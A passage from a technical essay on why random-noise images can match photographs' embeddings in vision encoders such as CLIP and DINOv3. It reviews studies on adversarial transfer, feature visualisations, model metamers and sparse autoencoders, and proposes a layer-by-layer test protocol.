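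Another result from Stevinson and colleagues suggests how that could happen. They trained pairs of toy networks from different random starts, with seven classes in two dimensions, and tested whether attacks on one also worked on the other. In the first version of the study, 18 per cent of attacks worked on both when the inputs were uncorrelated, 32 per cent when features were active in linked pairs, and 94 per cent when a cyclic pattern linked all the classes. Stronger correlations made the networks arrange their directions more alike. In the study's vision transformers, the directions for "cat" and "dog" tended to lie close together.

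Overlaps can thus reflect real relationships in the data. When they do, an interfering feature may also be weak evidence for the target, so the two accounts partly merge. They differ clearly only when the overlaps are accidental. The sparse canvases barely transfer between encoders, which fits either account.

Comparing model sizes doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. A larger encoder that stored the same features in more dimensions should have less interference, and the sparse search did succeed less often on larger versions of DINOv3. But Stevinson and colleagues note that larger models also tend to represent more features, so superposition doesn't necessarily decrease as models grow.

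## Measurements inside the encoder, and tests that would separate the explanations

Non-robust features and superposition could each make a noise image's embedding match a photograph's, so measuring the embedding alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Their effects should differ in earlier layers. If the noise contains non-robust features that also occur in photographs of the target, some early units should respond to both. If superposition makes unrelated features interfere, the early layers should show little that is specific to the target, and target activity should appear only where many weak signals add up. Researchers have already traced other kinds of synthetic images through networks layer by layer.

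### Synthetic class images in Inception-V1

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) studied feature visualisations, which are images researchers use to work out what a unit in a network responds to. A gradient search makes each image by starting from random noise and raising the unit's activation as far as it can. The study used Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and chose units in its last layer, where each unit stands for one class.

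For every layer, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. Write $s_\ell$ for the average correlation in layer $\ell$ between a visualisation and photographs of its class, $b_\ell$ for the average between two photographs of the same class, and $u_\ell$ for the average between photographs of different classes. Their score is

$$\frac{s_\ell - u_\ell}{b_\ell - u_\ell}.$$

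A visualisation scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of another class does.

The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for a picture of a pizza were. The score rose in the last third, but part of that rise was inevitable because the search had directly raised the last layer's activation for the class. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that similar activations late in the network may have arisen along different paths.

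This fits the idea that synthetic images reach their targets by a route that photographs don't use, as the blending experiment by Gupta and colleagues also suggested. It is weaker evidence against non-robust features than it looks, because a few matching units barely change a correlation over a whole layer. If 100 out of 100,000 activations matched perfectly and the rest were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.001, yet those 100 might decide the class. A matching noise image may also have to share more intermediate activations with the photograph than a visualisation would, because it has to reproduce a whole embedding rather than excite one unit.

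The group also showed how much a network's response to synthetic images can change while its response to photographs stays the same. They added small circuits to Inception-V1, each with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualisations and switches between two units accordingly. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs but give a visualisation of a doughnut. Adding these circuits to every last-layer unit lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer give nearly identical visualisations, without changing accuracy, by adding filters that don't activate on photographs.

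These constructions prove that good performance on photographs doesn't determine how a network treats other images. The account based on untrained regions depends on this. The constructions don't show that ordinary training produces such circuits, but the silent filters resemble the negative biases in the superposition account, because in both cases a search can find images that exceed a threshold photographs never reach.

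### Model metamers, from AlexNet to CLIP

In vision science, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made images that are metamers for a network and asked people to name what the images showed. Their method is similar to the gradient search from random pixels, but it can match any layer, not only the last.

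They started from faint grey noise and took 24,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert},$$

where $A$ holds all the activations in the chosen layer for a photograph and $A'$ holds those for the current image. A close match in one layer carries through to every later layer, because each layer computes its output from the one before. Earlier layers can still differ. Metamers made for successive layers therefore show how much of a photograph's appearance the network still requires at each depth.

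The group kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's more closely than chance on each of three measures, judged against a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label. These checks make the experiment better evidence that noise can match a photograph than Salman and colleagues' examples from random starts, which came with no figures for the match.

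People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. The 400 source photographs came from ImageNet, 25 for each category, and no participant saw more than one version of any photograph. In an earlier laboratory test, people named 89 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. The table shows how well they named metamers from the last layers.

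| Networks | Participants | Naming of last-layer metamers |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG-19, CORnet-S, ResNet50 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet | 22 | Near chance |
| CLIP's ResNet50 and ViT-B/32, and three other networks trained on larger datasets | 21 | Near chance |
| Three ResNet50s trained without labels | 21 | Near chance |
| ResNet50 and AlexNet, trained on images with altered textures | 21 | No better than after ordinary training |
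| Adversarially trained ResNet50s | 20 | Better, but still below photographs |
| Adversarially trained AlexNets | 20 | Better, but still below photographs |

For CLIP's ViT-B/32, Feather and colleagues made metamers at nine points, from the patch layer to the output of the final linear layer. In all ten networks of the first two rows, people's accuracy at classifying the metamers fell from the early layers to the late ones, while the networks classified metamers from every layer as accurately as photographs. Many metamers from late layers look like noise, and people's wrong answers to them followed no reliable pattern, so the images don't seem to resemble another object.

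The exact null space of ViT-B/32's patch layer can't explain this decline, because it already has its full effect at the first of the nine points. The later layers must also respond weakly to many changes that would make the picture unrecognisable. The networks trained without labels gave similar results, so neither captions nor class labels are necessary for this.

Adversarial training made late metamers easier to name in every variant the group tried, while training on random changes of the same size did not. This supports the non-robust-feature account, which holds that adversarial training removes faint patterns. But across 25 adversarially trained networks, the degree of robustness did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099).

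Two modified AlexNets support the same conclusion. One filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other has a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. They were equally robust to small adversarial changes, yet the first had much more recognisable metamers. Its advantage was mainly in the middle layers and small in the last ones, so this comparison is weaker evidence about final embeddings. Still, if matching images looked like noise only because networks rely on non-robust features, recognisability should have tracked robustness more closely. Non-robust features could still be the only reason, because the tests measured robustness around photographs, which may be a poor guide to how much a network uses faint patterns in noise.

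A smoothness penalty in the search also made metamers of an ordinary AlexNet easier to name, but by less than adversarial training did. The penalty tended to make the match worse, which confirms that making an image look more natural can make it match less closely. At the strongest setting, only 2 of the 400 metamers for AlexNet's first layer passed the checks. The penalty is a simple one on differences between neighbouring pixels, so searches over several resolutions might still produce better pictures.

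Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet50, although many of them had been trained on the same ImageNet photographs. They recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 layers of the visual networks, the metamers that people recognised were mostly the ones that other networks recognised too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has idiosyncratic invariances, meaning changes to an image that don't affect its response but do affect the responses of other networks.

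This is evidence against the idea that the metamers consist of patterns that every network learns from ImageNet, but it doesn't rule out a faint shared pattern. The images that the other networks had to classify were mostly noise, and their responses to the noise could have masked such a pattern.

### Sparse autoencoders and patching in CLIP

Comparisons of whole layers can't show which features carry a match, but a sparse autoencoder may. In the form that *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses on CLIP's image embeddings, it approximates an embedding $a$ by

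$$\hat a = W_g\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_f\,a).$$

The matrix $W_f$ turns the embedding into a list of feature activations, and $W_g$ turns that list back into an embedding. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the feature activations, so that only a few features are active for any one image. The quality of the features depends on the encoder. The study used CLIP models trained on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million web images with text, because models based on ImageNet-Captions gave poorly interpretable features.

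Autoencoder features can also be adjusted to change the encoder's output. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* does this to defend against typographic attacks, in which writing a word such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. The paper reports state-of-the-art results for this defence. These pictures are not noise images, but the same method could suppress the target's features while the encoder processes a noise image, which would show whether the match depends on them.

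*Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses a Contextual Dependency Score to describe features in several CLIP encoders by their information scope as well as their meaning. The score might help show whether the features active in static respond to a few patches or depend on the whole image. This matters for sparse edits, where a few hundred dots scattered over the image jointly produce the match.

Patching is a more direct test of causation. It copies chosen activations from the run on one image into the run on another, recomputes the later layers and measures how the output changes. If copying ten feature activations from a noise image into a run on ordinary static restores most of the match, those ten features were enough to produce that much of it. Gupta and colleagues' search uses only similarity scores, so they recorded no internal activations, and their canvases would be good candidates for this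 analysis. Autoencoder features would probably represent these canvases to some extent, since the feasibility study on CLIP's ViT-B/32 found that such features could represent attacks on photographs.

### Which explanations can hold together

Images have more pixels than their embeddings have numbers, which explains how many images can match. Untrained regions explain why training didn't remove these matches. Neither explains which pixel patterns change the embedding, so both can be true alongside either of the other two explanations.

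Non-robust features and superposition are both explanations of those patterns, and they disagree only on whether the patterns predict the target in real photographs. Both can be partly right about a single image, because a search can combine a faint texture that does occur on spaniels with traces of unrelated features. The useful measurement is then how much each contributes to the match.

### What each explanation predicts

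The table sets six possible tests against the four explanations. "No prediction" means that the account is compatible with any result.

| Test | More pixels than embedding numbers | Untrained regions | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at which a noise image's activations approach the target's | No prediction | No particular layer, but middle-layer activity unlike that of photographs | Some target-specific activity from early layers on | Little target-specific activity until weak signals add up |
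| Active features in a sparse autoencoder | No prediction | Poor approximation by features learned from photographs | Features that photographs of the target also activate | Many weak features, unrelated to the target if the overlaps are accidental |
| Transfer between encoders that differ only in random seed | No prediction | Low | High | High if overlaps follow the data, low if they are accidental |
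| Pixel change needed as input and embedding sizes vary | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Larger change if hidden layers widen and the number of features stays the same |
| Image and caption targets after training closes the modality gap | No prediction | Noise loses its lead over photographs on captions, with no change for image targets | No change | No change |
| Accuracy on photographs after training on noise images labelled by target | No prediction | Near chance | Above chance | Above chance only if overlaps follow the data |

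**Random seeds.** Encoders that differ only in their random seed have the same design, data and loss, so a pattern that predicts the target for one should be available to the others. The five seeds in the sparse-edit experiments don't test this, because they changed the search's random proposals and not the encoder's weights. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) provide some guidance from toy networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, an updated version of their earlier study, they report that the share of attacks that transfer rises from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' feature directions become more alike.

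High transfer between CLIP encoders would therefore not prove that the noise contains predictive patterns, since superposition can also produce it. Low transfer would be more informative, because it would be evidence against the noise containing patterns that every copy learns. Another pair of encoders could be trained from the same starting weights with the data in a different order. If images transferred well within that pair but not between encoders with different starting weights, the match would be largely due to the random starting weights.

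**Input and embedding size.** A larger image needs a smaller change per pixel only if the encoder uses the extra detail. Suppose an encoder takes images 448 pixels wide, averages each 2×2 block of pixels, and then does exactly what a 224-pixel encoder does. The search has four times as many values to adjust, but the most efficient change is the same for every pixel in a block, and it has to be as large as before.

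Changing only the width of the final embedding isn't a good test of superposition either, because a match with a photograph needs interference in earlier layers. The effect of width is harder to isolate in those layers, since a wider layer may also store more features. Varying weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could instead produce encoders of the same size that differ in how crowded their features are. Stevinson and colleagues found that weight decay can push features into shared dimensions even when the network has no added narrow layer. However, it might also change how steeply the encoders respond to pixels.

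**Closing the gap.** This test needs an encoder trained with a loss that closes the modality gap. Shifting an ordinary encoder's embeddings after training would not be enough, because the shift automatically penalises noise images optimised before it. The test also needs a control encoder trained for equally long with the ordinary loss. For each encoder, the search would run once towards captions and once towards photographs. The main measure would be a noise image's score minus the average score of real photographs on the same caption. The noise image's rank among those photographs also matters, because closing the gap may change how similar unrelated images are. If noise images kept their full lead over photographs, the modality gap would not be the cause.

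**Training on noise.** Ilyas and colleagues used photographs as the training images in their relabelling experiments. Replacing them with noise images would remove any remaining visible content. A new network with a different design would be trained to assign each noise image to the class of its target, then tested on real photographs. Accuracy clearly above chance would show that the noise contains usable information about the classes.

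Failure would be harder to interpret, because a network that has seen only static may do badly on photographs whatever the static contains. To check this, a second training set could add a faint photograph of the labelled class to each of the same static images, changing each image by the same total amount as the search did. If a network could learn from those images but not from the matched ones, the failure would be good evidence against predictive patterns.

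### A protocol for following noise through the layers

The layer-by-layer test can combine the methods of Geirhos and Feather with autoencoders. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 is a suitable main model. Its 196 patch vectors have 768 numbers each, for a total of 150,528, the same as the number of pixel values in the input image. The dimension count therefore doesn't force the network to lose information before the end, when it discards every vector except the class token. Repeating the test on DINOv3's ViT-B/16 would check whether the result depends on training on captions.

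The test uses 200 ImageNet classes, with one target photograph $p$ from each. For every target, gradient searches start from three different images of uniform random pixels, giving 600 runs. A run succeeds if the cosine similarity between the resulting image's embedding and that of $p$ reaches 0.95, and $p$ ranks first in a bank of 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class. The results should include failed runs, because dropping them could leave only the targets that are easy to match.

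**Controls.** Each target needs four comparison images:

- the random starting image $x_0$, before the search changes it;
- an unrelated photograph $u$ from another class;
- a second photograph $p'$ of the target's class;
- a noise image $x'$ that starts from the same $x_0$ but whose target comes from another class.

The last of these matters because searching towards any photograph may make static produce more photograph-like activity in general. Comparing $x$ with $x'$ removes this general effect and leaves what is specific to the target.

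**Layer comparison.** After each of the 12 blocks, record the class token and subtract its average over 10,000 ordinary photographs. Without this subtraction, the part common to all images would dominate the comparison. Write $c_\ell(x)$ for the cosine between the result for $x$ and the result for $p$ after block $\ell$. The score is

$$R_\ell = \frac{c_\ell(x) - c_\ell(x')}{c_\ell(p') - c_\ell(u)},$$

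with numerator and denominator each averaged over the targets. A value of 0 means that the noise image shows nothing specific to its target, and 1 means that it shows as much as a second photograph does. In the last blocks the score can exceed 1, because the search demands a closer match than two photographs of the same class usually have. The comparison can start only after the first block, since the class token enters that block with the same value for every image.

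The untouched static should have the same average cosine with its assigned target as with the other targets, and any difference would mean the procedure has a fault. If the score varied between targets with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 200 targets would have a standard error of about 0.02, so an early-layer score of 0.1 would be easy to detect.

**Feature comparison.** Because a layer's overall similarity can miss a few important units, the next step is to train a sparse autoencoder on photograph activations after each block. Let $a_i(x)$ be the activation of feature $i$, and let $g_i$ be the slope of the final cosine with respect to it. The contribution of that feature to the match is roughly

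$$m_i = \bigl(a_i(x) - a_i(x_0)\bigr)\,g_i .$$

For the features with positive contributions, the effective number at work is

$$n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i m_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}.$$

The effective number of contributing features is 5 when five features contribute equally and 1,000 when a thousand do, and a long tail of tiny contributions adds little to it. The share of the total that comes from features relevant to the target is just as important. A feature is relevant if it is more active in other photographs of the target's class than in photographs generally. Repeating the calculation with a randomly chosen class gives the share expected by chance.

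These contributions are calculated on the assumption that the later layers respond linearly, so they should be checked by patching. The test is to reset the features with the largest contributions to their values in the starting noise image, recompute the later layers, and count how many resets it takes to remove half of the gain in cosine similarity. Resetting the same number of other active features shows how much of the loss any disturbance would cause.

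The autoencoder also needs a check, because it was trained only on photographs. The test is to replace the noise image's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and measure the final cosine again. If the match disappears, the autoencoder's features don't capture whatever produced it, and the contributions can't be used to distinguish between non-robust features and superposition.

The non-robust-feature account would lose support if the relevant share stayed at its chance level in every block before the target features appeared, provided that the autoencoder preserved the match. It would count against superposition if a handful of features accounted for most of the match in every block and photographs of the target activated the same features. The account based on untrained regions predicts unfamiliar activity in the middle layers, so it would lose support if the autoencoder approximated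 noise images as well as photographs and the noise images' activations were as close to those of real photographs as a new photograph's are.

No result would count against the explanation that images have more pixels than embeddings have numbers, because a failed search for a matching noise image may only have been too weak. The result could also be mixed. If 70 per cent of the contribution came from relevant features, compared with 50 per cent for a random class, the noise would contain some real evidence for its target along with considerable interference.
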